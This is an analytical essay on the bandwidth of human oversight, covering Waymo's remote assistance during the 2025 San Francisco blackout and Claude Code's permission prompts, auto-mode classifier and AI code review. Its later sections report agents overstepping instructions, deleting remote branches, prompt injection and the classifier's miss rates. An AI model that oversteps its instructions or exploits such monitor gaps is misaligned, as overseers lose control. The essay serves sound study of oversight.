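Sahai and Mitter showed in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that a controller on an unreliable link must correct its old mistakes quickly, so a high average capacity is not enough. If it misread a report ten seconds ago, the error has since doubled ten times. To keep the cart's average squared distance finite, the chance that an old mistake remains uncorrected must fall by more than a factor of four each second. If a noisy link can never deliver a bit with certainty,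 the cart is much more likely to stray very far than it would be under a bell curve. Sahai and Mitter also found that a machine with several unstable modes requires a separate reliable stream of messages for each mode.

The link's data rate may also vary. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for stabilizing a system over such links. The average rate can mislead. If the cart's link carries 3 bits in half of all seconds, at random, and nothing in the others, its average of 1.5 bits per second is comfortably above the minimum. But the square of the window's width is multiplied by 4 in a second without data and by 1/16 in a second with data, so its expected value roughly doubles every second. The cart is fine most of the time, but the rare long gaps in data are disastrous.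 Telukunta and colleagues are therefore right to ask that oversight capacity be sufficient at peak load, whatever the weaknesses of their inequality.

The theorem also assumes that both ends know the growth factors. Suppose the controller knows that the cart is exactly 10 metres from the crest, but the growth factor could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. A second later the cart is somewhere between 15 and 25 metres away. Even a perfect report of the cart's position cannot prevent this uncertainty, so later reports have to remove it as well. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can be enough even when the growth factor is random and has no upper limit.

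### How much an observation is worth

The data-rate theorem applies to repeated control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a more general limit on what a controller can achieve with a single action. Open-loop control means acting without looking at the system, and closed-loop control means looking first. Writing ΔH for the reduction in the system's entropy, the limit is

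ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system X and the controller C, or how much information the controller has about the system's state. Each bit lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond the most it could remove without observing the system.

Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. Without looking, it can't reduce the uncertainty, since flipping a random switch leaves it random. If the controller looks first, it gains one bit and can make sure the switch ends at 0. A controller with a third action, "set to 0", would not need to look.

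The limit restates the entropy form of Ashby's law, where the regulator's useful contribution, H(R) − H(R|D), is also a mutual information. The open-loop term corresponds to Ashby's K, the passive blocking that a tortoise's shell provides. The same limit gives the data-rate theorem's minimum. If every available action at least doubles the controller's uncertainty, ΔH(open) is at most −1 bit, and the controller has to learn at least one bit per step to keep its uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd worked this out for a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow quickly.

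For agent systems, the "set to 0" action matters most. Restoring a database from last night's backup puts it in the same state whatever the agents did during the day. A person can order this with one bit, without knowing what went wrong. But restoring the backup also erases the day's good work, and it can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so it covers only part of what agents do.

The limit has two gaps. First, low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient, because a system that always ends up in the same wrong state also has low entropy. Second, the limit covers only one action. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out this restriction in an earlier theorem of the same form. They instead calculate how much information about the world is in a rule for acting that earns the most reward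 over many steps. With n states of the world, m possible actions in each, and no prior knowledge favouring any action, the rule contains n log₂ m bits. For 1,000 states and eight actions, that is 3,000 bits, which need not come from the goal-setter.

### Growth factors for AI agents

An engineer would ask which of the cart's errors grow if nobody intervenes, and how fast. That question carries over most directly to agents. An agent that misspells a function's name usually gets an error message within seconds and fixes the mistake. If it writes a false assumption into a shared plan, other agents may build on it for a week. A supervisor with little bandwidth should spend it on errors that grow like this, and should try to add local checks so that agents catch and fix them quickly themselves.

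The theorem's numbers do not apply to agent systems. It needs a fixed target, a state that engineers can describe with a few quantities, and known growth factors. An agent that deletes a customer's files has not drifted from a target at a steady rate. Even for ordinary nonlinear machines, holding a machine near a point and keeping it under control from any starting position are fundamentally different problems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*. In linear systems, the same methods handle both.

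Some recent papers on AI agents borrow these limits without deriving them for agents. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, restate Ashby's link between regulation and channel capacity, but that link gives no number for any agent without a growth rate. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) proposes a data-rate inequality for systems with several controllers, but calls it "a conjectural template, not a theorem".

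Other work does derive limits, but for different problems. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats each AI agent in a chain as a link that sometimes flips a bit. An agent that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a capacity of about 0.71 bits per use, and the agent with the lowest capacity limits the capacity of the chain. The mathematics is sound for such links, but an agent's work is rarely a single yes or no, and its errors are rarely independent.

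*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) derives a limit on what an AI model can learn about people's values from their feedback. More data of the same kind cannot remove this limit. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that such feedback carries about 1 to 2 bits per comparison between two answers, but its prediction for training holds only if the gap between human and AI has a particular mathematical structure. Both papers concern the goal message that people send during training, and a limit on that message doesn't establish how many corrections a working agent needs.

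### The sensor has to be honest and competent

The theorem also relies on an encoder at the sensor's end of the link to choose what to send. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations*, note that standard data-rate theorems "implicitly assume optimal encoding capability". This assumption fails when the sensor is a camera or radar that nobody can redesign to send exactly the right bits. Li and colleagues proved that the observations themselves must then carry information about the unstable modes at least as fast as those modes expand, however fast the link is.

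A sensor that sends false reports is worse than none. Suppose the cart is half a metre to the right of the crest and the sensor reports "left". Without a push, the cart would be 1 metre to the right a second later. The controller acts on the report and pushes it a further metre to the right, so it ends up 2 metres away, outside the window where the controller has calculated it must be. This happens even though the sensor sends its one bit per second on time and the controller responds correctly to the report.

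In an agent system, the encoder is whatever writes the summaries and alerts that people read, often another AI model or even the agent whose work is being described. Guo and Guo (2026) show in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* that such an encoder can fail even when it is not dishonest and has unused space. They gave language models long logs in which services gain and lose permission to act, then asked whether a particular service currently had permission. One model had to keep a running ledger of at most 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. Its final ledgers averaged only 171 tokens, but just 8 of 80 mentioned the permission in question, because the model had dropped entries it classified as inactive. The same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when it saw them one at a time.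 When a fixed program used those interpretations to update a table, and the model read the current state from that table, it answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

They also proved a limit for summaries that quote log lines without regard to their order, as a search by relevance might. If a permission has changed m times and the summary quotes b lines, even a perfect reader will be wrong with probability at least 1/2 − b/(m − 1), averaged over two histories that differ only in the order of the last two changes. With 21 changes and two quoted lines, that is at least 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Unlike the borrowed inequalities, this is a theorem about a kind of memory that people build for agents. It concerns what a reader can know, not whether anyone can keep the agents under control.

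An encoder also can't report what it can't observe. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that an AI system's records may show how often its answers pass automatic checks without showing whether they meet experts' standards. It derives the minimum number of expert evaluations an organisation needs to guarantee quality while still automating much of the work. Running the AI system more times can't replace these evaluations.

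Those evaluations, and reading the raw logs directly, give people a second link that does not pass through the summariser, and this link can be narrow. If 5 per cent of summaries are false, a person who compares 20 randomly chosen summaries with the logs has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one false summary. Whether they notice it depends on how well they can read the logs and whether the agents have left anything out of them.

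## Remote human help for robotaxis, and what happens when every car calls at once

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. About 70 people at a time answer questions from some 3,000 cars, so a narrow human link serves a large number of machines. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left a detailed public record of how such a link can fail. The important questions in a case like this are what disturbs the system, what absorbs the disturbance, what has to pass through a person, and what nobody regulates.

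### What the car does and what the person does

Most disturbances on a city street happen too fast for a remote person to handle, so the car's own software has to respond when a cyclist swerves or a van reverses out of a drive. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the work left to people. When a car reaches a construction site with an unusual pattern of traffic cones, its software may send a remote worker a question, such as which lane the cones close off. The worker can watch live video from the car, view a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and rewind the recording. They can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software checks the proposed path against current conditions and can reject it.

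In Ashby's terms, the car is the regulator, and the worker supplies a small selection that the car could not safely make alone. The car makes the thousands of small corrections to steering and speed on the same trip without remote help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the workers respond only to requests and do not watch the cars in between. It reports about 70 people on duty worldwide and 3,000 vehicles. Waymo published it the day it replied to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff.

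Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's letter to the senator says its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. The letter says the staff work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half in each country. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the worker then returns to a shared pool to take the next request from any car. In most cases the car's software resolves the problem itself before anyone replies.

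Wrong answers from remote workers are a better reason for concern than the workers' distance from the car, which worried Senator Edward J. Markey's office. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and about 250 milliseconds for the overseas ones. That difference would matter to someone steering the car, but it is small compared with the seconds a worker needs to look at a scene and answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car's software can reject bad advice, but that did not help in this case.

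All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can work out how many cars 70 people can serve.

### How many machines one person can serve

Roboticists call the number of machines one person can serve *fan-out*. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall helped to develop the measure in the early 2000s. It depends on the neglect time NT, which is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and the interaction time IT, which is how long a person needs to put it right. One common version of the formula is

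fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

While the person attends to one machine, NT/IT others can run unattended, and the 1 is for the machine being attended to. If a car drives for an hour between calls and each call takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 60/0.5 + 1 = 121, so 70 people could in principle serve 8,470 cars.

Waymo's published figures work out to about 43 vehicles per person on duty. If calls took 30 seconds, each car would have to call every 21 or 22 minutes to keep that person continuously busy. Each person may be covering far fewer than 43 active cars, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

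The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that the next machine needs help just as the person finishes with the last one. Real calls bunch together by chance, though a large shared pool of workers smooths out most of the bunching. If 3,000 cars each call about once an hour for 30 seconds, at unrelated times, then 25 workers are busy on average. The number would seldom rise above 40 by chance, so a pool of 70 would hardly ever keep a car waiting.

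Long calls also take up a disproportionate share of the pool's time. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says robotaxi holdups in San Francisco take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. If one call in 40 kept one worker busy for 20 minutes and the others took 30 seconds each, that one call would take about as much time as the other 39 combined.

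One person can sometimes direct many machines without answering each of them. In a field exercise for OFFSET, a robot swarm programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one commander supervised about a hundred ground robots and drones at an army urban training site. Julie Adams and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate the commander's workload during the missions (*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, yet the commander completed the missions. This result comes from a single commander, who belonged to the team that built the control system. Directing a swarm is also easier than helping a fleet of robotaxis, because orders can go to whole groups and a mission can survive the loss of a few drones, whereas a single robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance.

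### When the calls have one cause

The calculation for the pool of 70 treats each car's trouble as unrelated to every other car's. This independence is a constraint in Ashby's sense because it rules out most of the ways 3,000 cars could call, but it no longer holds when the cars' troubles share a cause.

Suppose 1,000 cars call at the same moment, 70 people answer, and each call takes 30 seconds. The staff handle 70 cars in the first half-minute and 980 in the first seven minutes, so the last 20 cars wait seven minutes for an answer. The delay comes from the calls arriving together, since each call is as easy as before and the same people are answering at the same speed.

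A single burst of calls would eventually clear, but in a power cut a car that gets its answer drives on to the next dark traffic light and may call again. If 800 cars each needed confirmation after every two minutes of driving, the fan-out would fall from 121 to 2/0.5 + 1 = 5, so 70 people could keep up with only 350 cars. With 800 cars, the staff would still answer 140 calls a minute, but each car would get an answer only once every 5.7 minutes. It would spend two of those minutes driving, half a minute on the call and 3.2 minutes waiting in the road.

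These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fan-out depends on street conditions as well as on the staff and the cars. A fire at an electricity substation can change it for a whole fleet within an afternoon.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and, in some cases, to ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company set up these checks out of caution when the service was young, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

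Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled. Its representative called the numbers trade secrets at a conference held by the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. The company detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

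The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The total counts stops, at an average of nearly two per car, though some news reports gave it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. The cars' own software handled most of the disturbance, but the rest was still enough to fill the channel to the human helpers.

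Stopping to wait for advice is a cautious choice for one car in doubt, but hundreds of cars doing it together can block a city's streets. Nobody was regulating how many stopped at once. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars in the city's records between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Another stood in the way of firefighters arriving at the burning substation, and a third blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. Agency staff think the true number of incidents was higher, because people responding to an emergency put that work before recording them.

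Waymo's hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews also backed up. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Spread over five hours, that is only about half of one person's time, although others may have been calling too. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the hotline delays on the same surge in requests from the cars. If so, reserving a few people for the hotline alone could have greatly reduced the delays.

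Some messages went through the mayor, Daniel Lurie. He texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 pm about the car on Grant Avenue and sent more locations over the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 8:24 pm she confirmed that all the locations were clear and said her teams had cleared them before 7. Texting between two executives is a very narrow control channel. It could get a particular car moved, but they could not have dealt with 829 cars this way.

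### Was the shortage really one of people?

The account of a queue comes mainly from Waymo, and the cars may instead have lost their connection to the remote staff. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. More staff would not have helped cars that could not reach them. The sharp rise in requests at 5 pm fits a queue better, since a car without a connection cannot send a request, but both problems may have occurred in different streets. Knowing where and for how long each car stopped would help to separate the two, but Waymo has asked the regulator to keep those details confidential.

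At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management said that the location of the remote staff had played no part. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that he also described systems for adding staff when demand rises. Myrna Melgar, a city supervisor at the hearing, called the company's support "adequate for the day-to-day". According to the letter to Markey, Waymo forecasts demand from past requests by city and time of day, along with expected trips and mileage. Such forecasts suit many unrelated requests but give little warning of a substation fire, and the extra staff did not arrive in time to prevent the backlog.

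Dispatchers had a similar problem earlier, on 8 June 2025, during another emergency. They had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Then too, it took a text from the mayor to get one.

### One answer for the whole fleet

After the power cut, the cars' questions were no longer spread out in time, but many of them were now the same question. Answering a thousand unrelated yes-or-no questions can take up to 1,000 bits, but one bit is enough if they are all the same question and someone can send the answer to every car.

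Waymo's main change is that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces their requests for help. Cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", the product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The person who marks the region supplies only the information common to all the cars, and each car still has to look for pedestrians and take its turn at each junction.

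Waymo has also added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. In December, nearly an hour passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of the service. The alert tracks the total number of these requests, which no single car or remote worker could see. Waymo told the supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not give numbers.

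These changes are good preparation for the next power cut, but they will help less with a shared cause that nobody has thought of, because someone has to recognise what the cars' questions have in common before answering them all at once. A wrong instruction sent to a whole region could also mislead hundreds of cars, whereas wrongly approving a single crossing endangers only one.

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports two proposals. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Cummings called for backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would shorten any queue, but a reserve large enough for the worst hour would have little to do on most days.

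### Rules that grow with the fleet

San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules in that proceeding.

The arithmetic supports the city's position on fleet size. The fleet of 3,000 cars keeps 25 workers busy on average, and a company might employ 50 to allow for chance variation. If the fleet grows to 12,000, the average rises to 100 workers but chance variation only doubles, so 150 workers would give the same protection, with fewer workers per car. In a citywide outage, however, four times as many cars may call at once, while the staff has only tripled. If 1,000 simultaneous calls became 4,000, the time to answer them all would rise from ten minutes to over 13. A company that staffs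 efficiently for ordinary days therefore becomes more exposed, as it expands, to events that make many cars call at once.

Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities by late 2026, according to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. If 70 staff were still on duty, each would cover about 57 vehicles instead of 43. Waymo expects better software to keep reducing requests per mile, so the higher ratio would not by itself mean longer waits on a normal day.

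California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted stricter regulations on 28 April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, report immobilised vehicles, and meet training standards for remote staff, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives 1 July 2026 as the date for the emergency-response provisions.

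The 30-second rule directly addresses the case of the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but it applies to the hotline, so a stalled car's own request for help can still wait in a queue. A quick answer may also not be enough, because remote workers sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle and firefighters then have to do it, as the fire department's deputy chief of operations told the March hearing. Waymo counted 62 manual retrievals during the blackout, nearly all by its own roadside crews or tow trucks.

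### Taking the cars off the road

Waymo cars were involved in traffic trouble again on 4 July 2026, when a breakdown prompted a city supervisor to send the company a letter of inquiry, KQED reported. On 18 November the shared cause was flooding from heavy rain in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through the flooded streets. Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, and it paused the service at about 11 am. A message about dark traffic lights does not help a car get through a flooded junction.

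Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 am and gave no date for resuming it, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Like restoring a database from a backup, this order works without anyone knowing what would have gone wrong. The timing matters. In December the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, probably in part because cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark junctions. A fleet that is already parked when the storm arrives needs no rescue and sends no requests for help. But nobody gets a ride, so the company is using the first of Ashby's remedies for a regulator that is too small, which is to accept a worse outcome.

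## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

Coding agents began under stricter human control than robotaxis, which ask a person for help only when their software is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes and runs software on its users' computers. In its original default mode, it asks the user for permission before each file change or command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and use a password it happens to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. Someone may have hidden instructions in a web page or file the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see. In one incident from the company's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted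 branches, which are parallel versions of the code, from a remote server.

With permission prompts, the user has to deal with all of this. In Ashby's terms, the user is the regulator as well as the goal-setter, and has only two replies, yes and no. Although the agent can propose millions of different commands, "no" works equally well against almost every harmful one, because a command that never runs does no damage. The user's difficulty is knowing when to say no, which the term H(R|D) measures in the entropy form of the law.

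### The information in a click

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97 per cent.

An answer that is easy to predict carries little information. If users approve 93 per cent of prompts, a click carries on average at most

−0.93 log₂ 0.93 − 0.07 log₂ 0.07 ≈ 0.37 bits,

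however complicated the command is. At 97 per cent, the maximum falls to 0.19 bits.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for permission requests. Each answer to a plan can therefore carry up to 0.96 bits, about five times as much as a permission click. People have opinions about how their software should work, but few have any about the options on a routine test command.

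An approval click carries very little information, even by human standards. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a skilled typist who strikes ten keys a second but conveys only about 10 bits, because English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit. Their other examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Ashby's general, who dictates 500 bits a minute, conveys about 8 bits per second.

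At that rate, a user who spends ten seconds on a prompt could express about 100 bits, but their click carries less than half a bit. A typed correction of twenty words would carry about as much information as 270 clicks.

The estimate counts only differences that change the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist pressing a key slightly harder, which adds nothing because the text stays the same. Zheng and Meister also leave out activities such as dancing, whose rate would be hard to define. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. This objection matters little here because reading commands is deliberate.

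More importantly for anyone supervising agents, the estimate of 10 bits per second does not measure judgement. A user can read a short command to delete a database in a couple of seconds, but may need twenty minutes to find out whether customers depend on that database. Nobody can therefore use the estimate to work out how many agents a person can supervise.

### Do users refuse the right commands?

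Approval prompts can be worthwhile even if the average answer carries little information. A smoke alarm's silence on a typical day also carries almost none, but the alarm is well worth having if it goes off in a fire. Similarly, one refusal that saves a company's customer records could justify thousands of routine clicks, provided that users refuse the right commands.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

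Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 is dangerous, and that users refuse 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and 3 per cent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, they refuse about 14 of the 100 dangerous commands and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones. On average, each click provides about 0.0015 bits of information about whether the command is dangerous, while removing all doubt would take about 0.08 bits per prompt.

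Three things weaken the study somewhat. Anthropic was about to make its automated check the default, and it sells a product that is more useful when it runs without interruption. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people protecting their own work may well do better. The fall over a session may also be partly because testers who click fastest are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even so, the commands were clearly dangerous, and users who did three times as well would still miss most of them.

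Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" through fatigue over a session and loss of skill over a longer time. Their position paper reports no new experiment but draws on decades of research into automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. The tester study supports the claim about fatigue but is too short to test the claim about skill.

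They also describe how approvals from tired reviewers could make agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train agents on it, the agents may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk, not something they have observed.

People may adapt to coding agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues object that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. The comparison is indeed weak, but users may still adapt by changing what they look at.

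Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. Anthropic's study did this once with each tester. An employer could do it every day and give a break to anyone who misses an error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge people's performance.

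### What experienced users do

Users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify what happened in Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used the tool fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

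Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign of active monitoring, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder gave the increase less weight, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

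The increase is hard to interpret because a user who approves every step has little need to interrupt. Some interruptions therefore probably replace refusals that the same people would have made at a prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures show that some people keep watching after they turn the prompts off, but not how closely they watch.

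Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and across 500,000 sessions it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. When users interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent).

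A question like this makes better use of a person's time than a routine prompt. Choosing among four equally plausible approaches carries 2 bits, more than ten times the most a click can carry at a 97 per cent approval rate. Robotaxis use their remote staff in much the same way. But the agent must detect its own uncertainty, and an overeager agent often doesn't. The agent that deleted the branches had misunderstood the instruction without detecting its mistake, so it had no reason to ask.

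By August 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all prompts. Unless the user has set up some other protection, nothing checks a command in these sessions before it runs. Asking too often can therefore lead users to turn prompts off, which leaves the system with less regulation than if it had asked rarely.

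### A model in place of the prompt

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses another AI model to approve or block actions. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check. For anything else, the model compares the proposed action with what the user has asked for and with a list of forbidden kinds of action. It is not shown the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides instead.

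Anthropic reported that the first version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The check missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true rate of such misses could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

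Anthropic wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Some of the 52 cases came to light because an employee refused the action at a prompt, so manual approval works for some people some of the time.

Evidence from ordinary use also favours the automated check, though less firmly than the tester study does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

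Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Its own staff had already switched, and the software developer Simon Willison reports that they told him almost every employee uses it. Whether people should trust one AI system to check another is a separate question, but auto mode does change the user's role. The user now decides in advance which systems to trust and which actions to forbid, as Ashby's C does, instead of answering each disturbance, as his R does.

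### The load on code review

People can still check an agent's work after it is done. Programmers usually submit their changes as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before the changes are merged into the main code. A pull request lets a reviewer cover many actions with one decision, but reviewers can run short of time here too.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of contributors also rose, so the company's total grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by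 a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each roughly doubled.

The company kept up mainly by having AI systems review the code. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

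These percentages understate the change because the volume of pull requests is now 3.1 times what it was. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. There are now 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of them have no human review.

Quality did not visibly decline. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat.

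The steady revert rate may mean that the company lost little when people read less code. Even at the start, about half of all pull requests were simply approved without comment, and tests and automated reviewers may now catch most of what careful readers used to catch. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

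The low revert rate may also mean that fewer people were in a position to notice faults, since someone has to find a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. Ashby's well-regulated bath leaves a temperature record with no trace of the day's disturbances, but a broken thermometer could produce the same record. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers with an agent may also find it quicker to fix a bad change than to revert it, which would keep the revert rate low even if there were many faults.

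He and his colleagues conclude that their findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands, might not affect the revert rate for years. A better test would trace later faults to the pull requests that introduced them, and compare pull requests that a person had read with those that nobody had.

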